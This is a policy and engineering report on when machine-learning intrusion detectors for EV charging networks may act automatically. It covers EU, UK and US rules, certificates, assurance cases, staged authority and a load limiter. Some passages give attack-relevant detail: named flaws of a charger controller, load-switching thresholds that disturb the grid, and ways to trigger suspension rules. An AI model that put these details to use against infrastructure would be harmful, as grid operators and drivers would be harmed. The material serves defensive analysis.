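The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2027 date applies to detectors for electricity supply.

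According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use on 2 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, with a later deadline for public authorities. Giving an alert-only detector the power to switch off chargers would very likely be such a change. It is less clear whether routine retraining on new data would be. The guidelines could still change, because Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026.

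The AI Act requires a high-risk system to have risk management, suitable training data, automatic logs and a way for people to oversee and stop it. The provider also has to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act does not specify a figure, so a provider could truthfully state 99.99% for a detector whose test data contained only eight normal flows.

### The United Kingdom

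Great Britain's smart charge point regulations apply to the sale of private chargers for homes and workplaces. They require the random delays described earlier and, since 30 December 2022, have also required each charger to have its own password, encrypted communication, secure updates and a log of security events.

The regulations also require a charger to check its own software when it starts. If it finds an unauthorised change, it must notify the owner and not connect to the network for any other purpose. The charger can still charge offline, so this automated response cuts off an outside attacker without changing the electrical load. The check is cryptographic and has a far lower error rate than a machine-learning detector.

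The regulations do not cover companies that send commands to chargers. *Large load controllers*, a UK government policy paper updated in March 2026, states that these companies have no cybersecurity duties in legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change that by adding "load control" to the essential services covered by existing network security rules.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover a company that can control appliances with a combined capacity of at least 300 MW. *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, from the law firm Foot Anstey, lists electric vehicles and charge points among these appliances. Capacity is the manufacturer's rated figure, so a company would reach the threshold with about 43,000 home chargers at 7 kW or 2,000 fast chargers at 150 kW. If only 10% of those fast chargers were in use, they would draw at most 30 MW. A company would therefore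 reach the threshold long before its usual load reached 300 MW.

The bill can still leave out companies that share a weakness. Two companies that each control 290 MW would both be exempt, although together they could switch up to 580 MW, more than the 480 MW that can be enough to reach Britain's traditional limit on how fast grid frequency changes. If both used the same management platform, one flaw could expose them both. The bill covers intermediaries that process a regulated company's control signals, but it would not cover the platform through these two companies, because neither would be regulated.

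Companies above the threshold would have to take proportionate security measures and report incidents that significantly affect their service. The energy department and Ofgem, the energy regulator, would jointly enforce these requirements. CMS's *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* notes that the bill also creates duties for managed service providers, which run other companies' IT. Those duties would help reduce the risk from suppliers whose accounts can reach chargers.

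The government's paper describes a hypothetical attack in which malware disables the control systems of a company managing 500 MW, causing demand to drop suddenly. A faulty detector could cause the same drop. The existing rules define an incident by its effect and do not require an attacker, so the company would probably have to report a drop caused by its own detector.

The House of Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026, and it was in committee in the House of Lords in early September, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The government proposed a further amendment on 19 October, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent their recurrence. Once the bill becomes law, the load-control duties will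 still need secondary legislation, and companies may then get a transition period.

The UK government's *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation that opened on 23 June, proposes a version of the Cyber Assessment Framework for companies that control large electrical loads. Regulators already use this framework for other essential services. Assessors judge whether a company has suitable security monitoring, but they do not measure the monitoring's error rates.

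### The United States

The US has no general cybersecurity law for charging operators. The main federal conditions apply to chargers built with federal money, under 23 CFR 680.106(h). States and other recipients must adopt physical and cybersecurity strategies that protect customer data, the chargers and the grid. These strategies "may include" topics such as monitoring and detection, incident response and independent testing, so a state can comply without requiring a detector. Li lists the same topics but calls them mandatory, which is stronger than the regulation's wording.

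States can set stricter conditions in their contracts. The Joint Office of Energy and Transportation's *Cybersecurity for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* offers sample clauses for this purpose. A contract could also require an operator to report false alarms, which no federal rule requires.

CIP-015-1, a reliability standard written by NERC and approved by the federal energy regulator in June 2025, is the closest thing to a legal duty to look for anomalies. It requires grid companies to monitor traffic inside their most important control networks and to detect and evaluate anomalous activity. The deadline is October 2028 for control centres and two years later for other covered sites.

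CIP-015-1 does not apply to chargers because NERC's authority covers only the bulk power system. Federal law excludes local distribution facilities, where chargers connect, from that system. A utility's control centre may notice the effect of a load-altering attack on the grid, but the monitoring required by CIP-015-1 would not show it the commands in a charging company's management system.

NERC's rules address the danger of switching large loads by requiring extra protection for control systems that can automatically disconnect 300 MW or more, the same figure as in the British bill. But the requirement covers only systems in an official load-shedding programme. It does not apply to a charging company that can switch off 300 MW, even though the physical effect would be similar.

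In December 2025, CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, so the guidance covers a detector connected to chargers. It is not binding, but it advises owners to consider whether AI suits the task, test it before use, keep people responsible for safety decisions and make sure the equipment can fail safely without it. Of the official texts, it applies most directly to automated responses.

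### Comparing NIST IR 8473 with real exploits

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Electric Vehicle Extreme Fast Charging Infrastructure*, also called IR 8473, helps organisations manage cybersecurity risk in fast charging. Li counts 108 subcategories of security outcomes and 422 references to other standards in it. The profile covers signed updates, approval of maintenance work and anomaly detection. NERC's security standards appear in 71 of the subcategories, so a charging operator can follow practices that it has no legal duty to adopt.

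In 2026, Li and Philippe Lin compared the profile's controls with attacks from the Pwn2Own Automotive contests. *How secure are cybersecurity standards for EV charging* (Laskov, 2026) calls the resulting map of attacks and weaknesses a treasure map for security researchers. Attackers can read the map too, although it lists defences next to the weaknesses.

Li's 2025 article examines in detail a Phoenix Contact charging controller that the security company NCC Group had broken into. The table shows four of the controller's flaws and where each standard addresses them.

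| Flaw | ISO 15118-20 | NIST IR 8473 | IEC 62443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update function without a login, which also resets a password | Outside its scope | Control of configuration changes | Software integrity |
| Configuration interface without a login | Outside its scope | Access control | Enforcement of permissions |
| Anyone can upload a file that the controller will run | Outside its scope | Control of file transfers | Protection against malicious code |
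| Maintenance services without encryption | Encryption required only on the vehicle link | Protection of data in transit | Session integrity |

A controller could meet all of ISO 15118-20 and still have every flaw in the table. The other two standards addressed the flaws, but the manufacturer did not have to follow them. Li adds that checking controls one at a time can miss attacks that combine several small flaws, like the one the researchers used to take over this controller. Penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, is better at finding such combinations.

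Löw (2026) notes that optional controls in the charging standards could prevent several demonstrated attacks, but that no overview shows how many installed chargers support them.

*Tap to Pwn* (Elia, 2026), a set of VicOne sales slides, counts 96 previously unknown charger flaws from 2024 to 2026 and describes all the affected products as certified. In one example, tapping any contactless card on a charger gave the holder administrator rights. VicOne sells tools for finding such flaws, and the slides do not identify the certificates. A certificate for electrical safety or OCPP compatibility is not evidence of security. The slides also do not compare certified chargers with uncertified ones, which might have more flaws. Still, the count shows that a buyer should not treat "certified" as proof that a charger is hard to attack.

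### What an IEC 62443 certificate covers

The IEC 62443 standards cover the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-1 covers how a manufacturer develops its products. Part 4-2 covers the security functions of a single component, such as logins, permissions and logs, while part 3-3 covers those of a complete system. Products and systems can also have one of four security levels, from level 1, which protects against accidental misuse, to level 4, which protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources. A buyer therefore needs to know which part and level a certificate covers, since "IEC 62443 certified" may refer only to the manufacturer's development process.

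These certificates are useful. A component that enforces logins would not have had the open configuration interface in Li's example, so no detector would have been needed to spot someone using it. But the certificates provide almost no evidence about a learned detector's decisions.

Suppose two edge servers have the same hardware, logins, signed updates and logs, and both hold a part 4-2 certificate at level 2. The first runs the charging-request detector by Chen and colleagues, and the second runs a faulty model that labels every request as normal. Each handles 50,000 requests a day, ten of them malicious, as in the earlier example.

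| | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|
| Part 4-2 certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious requests caught per day | 7 | 0 |
| False alarms per day | 2,400 | 0 |
| Safe to let it refuse charging automatically? | No | It would never act |

Both certificates can be entirely correct even if the model is useless at detecting intrusions, because the assessor checked only that unauthorised people cannot change the model and that the server records its alarms.

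A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, but a manufacturer might treat a retrained model as configuration data, as CrowdStrike did with its detection rules, rather than as a new version. Retraining could then completely change the detector's behaviour without affecting the server's certificate.

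## How to show that a detector can be trusted to act

A certificate can show that an edge server protects its detector from tampering, but an operator that wants the detector to switch off chargers also has to show that the detector's decisions are good enough to act on. Safety engineers usually do this with an assurance case, often called a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

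An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Suppose an operator claims that false alarms are rare, and its evidence is 90 days of records without one. The operator also has to argue that the next 90 days will be similar. If half the chargers receive new firmware on day 91, the records no longer support the claim, even though they are still accurate.

### A case for isolating one charger

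It is easier to make a case for a narrow permission than for a detector in general. Take the permission "this detector may isolate one charger for ten minutes" on a network of 20,000 chargers that deliver 50 kW each and handle 50,000 sessions a day. The operator has to define it more exactly:

- A switch that the charger's own software cannot override cuts the power.
- After ten minutes the power returns gradually, unless a person extends the isolation.
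- The detector cannot isolate the same charger again until a person has reviewed the alarm.
- The detector can isolate at most 20 chargers in any hour across the whole network.

The last two conditions prevent a detector that is allowed to isolate one charger from isolating all of them in turn. They also limit a driver's loss from a false isolation to 8.3 kWh, or roughly 45 km of driving.

The claim that this permission is acceptably safe rests on five sub-claims. The thresholds in the table are examples.

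| Sub-claim | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The detector catches the named attacks | At least 95% of varied test attacks | Independent attacks on real chargers |
| False isolation is rare | At most one a day on the whole network | 90 days of silent running on live data |
| Errors are not shared | No common fault makes it flag many chargers together | Deliberate faults on a test network, and the timing of false alarms |
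| The switched load stays capped | At most 1 MW in any hour | Proof and tests of a separate limiter |
| People can reverse the action | Staff can release any charger within two minutes | Unannounced drills, some with the mobile link down |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing such thresholds on existing standards, the performance of a comparable system or the views of experts and users. For example, an operator could compare the number of false isolations with the number of charging sessions that ordinary faults already interrupt.

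**Detection.** The case for trusting the detector has to name the attacks, such as a charger that draws more than its limit according to a separate meter. Catching all of 59 test attacks would show a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence, by the same sample-size rule as for false alarms. The attacks have to differ, because 59 copies of one attack are little better than a single test. Recall matters less here than it might seem, because a missed attack leaves the operator no worse off than it would be without automatic isolation, as long as the operator keeps its other safeguards.

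**False isolation.** The network handles 4.5 million sessions in 90 days. If the detector would have wrongly isolated a charger 70 times or fewer in that period, the operator can be more than 95% confident that the true average is below one false isolation a day. This assumes that the errors are independent and the period is typical.

The charging-request detector by Chen and colleagues would fail this test. Its roughly 2,400 false alarms a day would use up the hourly limit of 20 in about 12 minutes. There are so many partly because the researchers chose an alarm threshold that would accept at least 95% of normal requests. However, they had only 201 normal requests for setting the final threshold, far too few to find a threshold that only one normal request in 50,000 would exceed.

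**Shared errors.** If false isolations happen independently and average one a day, two will fall in the same minute about once every eight years, so even one such pair during silent running is a strong sign of a common cause. On a test network, the operator can also look for common causes directly by cutting the mobile connection, letting a certificate expire or loading a faulty model. NLR and Sandia National Laboratories have published a free test plan for charging certificates that includes failures such as revocation.

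An operator cannot tell from its own tests whether its detector will fail at the same time as a competitor's. The consultancy Frontier Economics (2026) argued in a response to Ofgem, the British energy regulator, that only the regulator can identify problems that arise because several companies use the same models, data or suppliers.

The cap on switched load should be set in megawatts rather than in chargers, because 20 chargers add up to 1 MW at 50 kW each but 7 MW at 350 kW each. Egner and colleagues cite simulations in which losing more than 5 MW within 4 milliseconds harms grid stability, and fifteen 350 kW chargers would exceed that threshold. Disturbing a national grid's frequency takes hundreds of megawatts, and the researchers describe the danger mainly as unstable voltage, which suggests a local problem. The cap should therefore apply to each local network as well as to the whole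 fleet.

**Reversal.** The ten-minute expiry matters most at night, when staff may take longer than that to respond. Staff also need a way to withdraw the detector's authority everywhere at once. Hawkins and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. An operator can measure this bias by adding a few deliberately wrong alarms to the normal queue and counting how many the staff reject.

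A good case also records the doubts that remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls these "defeaters" and uses them to show where an example argument about AI and cyberattacks is incomplete. In the charger case, defeaters might be that the 90 days did not include a cold spell, or that the same company made both the charger and the separate meter. If the operator cannot resolve a doubt like the second, it should withhold the permission, because the meter is supposed to provide independent evidence.

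### Guidance on machine learning and safety

AMLAS divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. For an operator, its most useful step is turning a general safety requirement into a measurable one. In one example, the requirement to locate pedestrians correctly becomes a rule that the box drawn around a person may be at most 10% too large in any dimension. For a charger detector, "do not strand drivers" could become "at most one false isolation a day".

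AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given. A detector could therefore meet every requirement in its AMLAS case even if the operator had set the load cap ten times too high. AMLAS also focuses on supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, so it fits a fixed classifier better than an anomaly detector or a model that keeps updating. The University of York programme that produced AMLAS has since published SACE, an eight-stage method for the whole system in its environment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

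International standards are less advanced. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment. The distinction is useful for chargers because a conventional limiter is much easier to verify than a learned detector.

A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will turn this material into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes the first part of the specification as a companion to existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI says the document also covers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. The comment period for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

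ISO has published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) for carmakers. In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), Ofgem asks for clear accountability, proportionate assurance and effective oversight, but this is good-practice guidance, not a technical safety standard. Charging operators therefore have to adapt general methods themselves.

### Four stages of authority

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends testing AI first on dedicated test systems, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in live operation. After that, an operator can extend a detector's authority in stages.

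| Stage | What the detector may do | Conditions for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Record the isolations it would have ordered | 90 days with at most 70 false isolations and no unexplained cluster; 59 of 59 test attacks caught |
| Advice | Recommend an isolation to staff, who decide | 90 days in which staff reject at least nine in ten deliberately wrong alarms; all release drills passed |
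| Limited automatic action | Isolate one charger for ten minutes, up to 20 an hour | A full year with every isolation reviewed and no shared error |
| Wider action | Isolate a whole site, for example | A new assurance case for each new power |

Silent running has to use live data from the whole network, because recordings from a few sites would leave out most charger models. The advice stage tests the staff as much as the detector. If the staff cannot tell a true alarm from a false one, they cannot supervise automatic action either.

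A year of isolating single chargers is not enough evidence to let a detector take wider action. If the detector flags 50 chargers within a minute, the cause could be a worm or a faulty update, and these require opposite responses. Evidence from single chargers is little help in judging which is more likely, so a person has to decide.

The operator also needs rules for withdrawing authority, written before anything goes wrong.

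| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Six or more false isolations in a day | Return to advice on the whole network |
| Hourly limit reached | Stop further isolations and call the person on duty |
| Drift alarm: the share of sessions with unusually high scores doubles for a week | Return to advice for the affected charger models |
| New model, threshold or data-processing software | Run the new version silently for 14 days, with at most seven false isolations, while the old one stays in service |
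| New charger firmware | Return to advice for those chargers until the detector passes its tests again |
| No data from one charger | Do not treat silence as a reason to isolate it |
| No data from more than 1% of chargers | Suspend automatic action and alert staff |

If the detector averages one false isolation a day, six in a day would happen by chance only about once in five years. For the drift alarm, "unusually high" could mean a score that only 1% of sessions exceeded during silent running. The alarm can show that normal behaviour has changed, but not whether the detector has started to miss attacks, so the operator should also replay known attacks every month.

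Chen and colleagues note that alarm thresholds need periodic recalibration, which the table treats in the same way as a new model.

An attacker may try to trigger these rules, for example by jamming the mobile network until the operator suspends automatic action. The fixed limits on switched load must therefore keep working without the detector. The chargers must also keep running when the operator suspends automatic action, or the suspension itself would cause a sudden change in load.

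### What tests and explanations can show

Red-team tests, in which independent experts attack the system, are the best way to find weaknesses that the developers overlooked. The team should know how the detector works and try to evade it and to provoke false isolations. Bean and Manias call for tests with attacks designed to blend in with normal protocol behaviour. Even if every attack fails, the detector may still have weaknesses that the team did not have time to find.

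Independent testing is important because developers tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Idaho National Laboratory developed Cerberus, a prototype that blocks harmful messages inside a fast charger, and also led its 2023 demonstration. The measurements are useful, but an outside team should repeat them before anyone relies on the system.

Trials on real hardware can show that a defence works only in theory. In the Idaho demonstration, the team tried to protect the charging cable's communication from radio interference with a shielded wire. They ran the attack with and without the shield, and the interference stopped the charging session from the same distance both times. The researchers think the shield reduced the background noise so much that the car and charger settled on a weaker signal, which was as easy to disrupt as the unshielded one. A trial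 on one charger cannot show whether thousands would fail together, but laboratories such as NLR can study this by emulating many connected systems.

An explanation can help staff check an alarm if it gives them something to verify, such as "the separate meter shows 62 kW and the charger reports 50." A list of the features that most influenced a neural network is harder to check and may make a wrong alarm look convincing. CISA calls it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for systems that control physical equipment. When isolation is automatic, staff read the explanation only afterwards, so it can help them correct later decisions but cannot prevent a wrong isolation.

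### Proofs and a limiter that can overrule the model

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program always obeys a stated rule. It is impractical to prove that a detector recognises every malicious request, because nobody can define "malicious" precisely enough. It is much easier to prove that a small, fixed program never lets the detector switch off too much load.

For each request to isolate a charger, such a limiter could apply one rule:

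allow the isolation only if S + P ≤ 1 MW

where S is the total rated power of the chargers isolated in the past hour and P is the rated power of the next one. The proof takes three steps:

1. At the start S is zero, so it is below the cap.
2. Each isolation that the limiter allows leaves S at or below 1 MW.
3. When an isolation becomes more than an hour old, S can only fall.

The total therefore never exceeds 1 MW in any hour, however badly the detector performs. The rule uses rated power because an attacker could falsify a charger's current reading.

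The proof does not cover its own assumptions, so tests have to check them. If the limiter loses S when it restarts, the detector could isolate 20 chargers before the restart and 20 more after it. If the detector can reach the switches by another route, the limiter offers no protection.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied a more sophisticated version to a small local grid. A neural network controls the voltage, and a simpler controller, which the researchers proved safe for their model of the grid, stands by. At every step, a decision module predicts what the network's next command would do and hands control to the simpler controller if

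predicted safety margin − largest prediction error ≤ 0

or if the grid is too close to its operating limits for the prediction to be valid. If the predicted margin is 0.05 and the prediction could be wrong by 0.08, the module switches. In tests on a real-time power system simulator, this kept the voltage within its limits even when the researchers attacked the neural network.

This shows that a system can be safe even if its learned controller is not trustworthy. However, the proof depends on an accurate model of the grid, and the microgrids had no more than three energy sources. A regional grid with thousands of chargers would be much harder to model. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup controller with checks during operation. They tested this on simulated robots and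 aircraft.

Charging also has no obvious safe fallback. If the limiter blocks the detector from isolating a charger, a hacked charger may keep running, but if it allows the isolation, a driver may lose power needlessly. The limiter can cap the harm the detector causes, but it can't ensure that the detector stops an attack.

### The dispute over human approval

Chen and colleagues hold that detection should only support decisions, because the response has to balance the risk to the grid against the inconvenience to drivers. Their caution is justified because their detector does not use the charger's rating, the driver's history, the tariff or the state of the local grid. Any of these could explain an unusual request, and a person can look them up.

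CISA similarly advises owners to limit how much AI actively controls physical equipment without a person involved, partly because problems can escalate before staff notice them. It also says that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

The argument for automatic action is that some attacks are too fast for people to stop. In the Idaho demonstration, a false command cut a charger from full power to standby in 4 milliseconds. Cerberus blocked the command automatically, and a person could not have done so in time. Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* listed possible uses of AI by network operators, including automated defences and actions such as dispatching energy to keep the system stable.

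Those who want human approval and those who favour automatic action agree that machines sometimes have to act alone, because people cannot respond within milliseconds and protective relays have disconnected faulty lines automatically for generations. They disagree over whether strict limits on the harm a detector can cause make up for weak evidence about its decisions. Those who want human approval doubt that anyone can foresee all the ways a learned model will fail. Supporters of automatic action reply that this matters little if the worst failure leaves 20 chargers without power for ten minutes.

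The second argument is stronger for permission to isolate a single charger, provided that the limiter is independent and the operator has shown that false isolations are rare. It fails for a fleet shutdown, because a limiter that lets the detector stop 20,000 chargers no longer limits the harm. Speed is a weaker argument for learned detectors than it first appears, because the safeguards against the fastest attacks work without an alarm. Learned detectors are most useful against attacks that take minutes, especially at sites without night staff.

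Human approval can also become a formality. If a detector raises 2,400 alarms a day, one person reviewing them all in an eight-hour shift would have 12 seconds for each and would soon approve them out of habit. This adds delay and leaves someone to blame, but it hardly improves the decisions. CISA recommends comparing a system's false positives with the rate of real events, which would reveal the problem before the operator relied on staff to solve it.

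### Who pays for a wrong action

The charging operator chooses the alarm threshold. When a false alarm isolates a charger, the driver cannot charge there and the site owner may lose customers. After a large error, the grid operator has to use reserves that all electricity customers pay for. A charging operator that bears none of these losses has little reason to reduce false isolations.

Automatic compensation would correct part of this. If the operator paid each affected driver €20, one false isolation a day would cost about €7,300 a year. With no limit on isolations, the detector by Chen and colleagues would make 2,400 false ones a day, which would cost €48,000 a day. The operator should pay without waiting to find out whether its staff, the detector's vendor or the charger's manufacturer made the mistake, because a driver has no way to know. The operator can then recover the money through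 its contracts.

According to *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary by AMO, the trade body for British meter operators, Ofgem has said that people and organisations must remain responsible for such decisions however much they automate. CISA says that vendors should tell their customers when they find signs that an AI product can take inappropriate action. Operators should write this duty into their contracts, since a fault found in one network may be present in every other network that uses the same model.

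Besides any report the law requires, an operator should disclose different things to different people after a wrong isolation:

- The driver should learn at once, on the charger's screen or in the app, that a security check paused the session, when power will return and how to get help or compensation.
- The vendor and other operators with the same detector need the software version and the cause.
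- The grid operator needs the time, place and size of any change in load large enough to matter.
- The public should get regular totals of automatic isolations, divided into confirmed attacks, false alarms and unresolved cases, together with the largest number at one time.

Unresolved cases need their own category, or an operator could make its detector look better by counting every unexplained alarm as an attack. Reliable totals also require good records. CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and times under its own identity, separate from those of users and other machines, so that investigators can tell whether the detector or a person gave an order. Operators can publish how often the detector was wrong without revealing the exact alarm thresholds, which would help attackers.

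Frontier Economics advises Ofgem against setting universal error rates before the evidence justifies them. That is reasonable while no operator has published field results, but regulators will not get the evidence unless operators disclose their errors. If operators reported their error totals in a standard format, regulators could compare networks now and decide on limits later.
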